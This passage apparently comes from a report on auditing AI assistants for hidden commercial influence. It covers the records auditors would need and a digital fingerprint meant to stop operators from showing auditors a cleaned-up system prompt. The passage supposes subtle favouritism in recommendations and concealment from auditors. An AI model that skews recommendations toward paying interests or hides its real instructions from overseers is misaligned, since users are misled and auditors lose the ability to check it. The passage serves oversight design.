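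Auditors would also need the complete text that reached the model for each answer, including the system prompt, retrieved pages and tool replies. Releasing real users' conversations would violate their privacy, but auditors could ask their own questions through ordinary accounts and receive the complete text for those.

Auditors would know where to look if they had a list of commercial deals, with their dates and what each payment depends on. Companies will want to keep these terms secret, and full public logs would help sellers learn how to manipulate the ranking. Giving access to a regulator or an independent auditor bound by confidentiality would address both objections.

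An operator could still prepare a clean system prompt for the auditor. One safeguard is to publish a daily digital fingerprint of the prompt and the list of deals, a short code that changes if anyone edits the files. Zhou and colleagues use the same technique to detect changes in their records. When the auditor later received the files, she could check that nobody had altered them. The fingerprint can't prove that the assistant used those files, so she would also have to compare her results with answers from accounts the operator didn't know about.

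Comparing the answers given to users with and without ads would not reveal an influence from training, which would affect both groups. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights cites the writer Alberto Romero's point that users can't check for subtle favouritism without access to the training data or fine-tuning. To detect such an influence, auditors would need operators to disclose whether revenue or engagement figures affected how they trained and selected their models. Operators would also have to keep old versions available so that auditors could give successive models the same questions and pages.

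Ji and colleagues also suggest using company data to measure how much of the growth in ad revenue came from more users, more ads per user, greater demand from advertisers and more money per ad. If revenue grew mainly because each user saw more ads, auditors would have a reason to check whether conversations had also become longer or more commercial.

Nobody can check whether higher commissions lead to better reviews, and then to more recommendations, without the commission rates for each product and date. Operators don't have these records, so the shops that run affiliate programmes would have to supply them.
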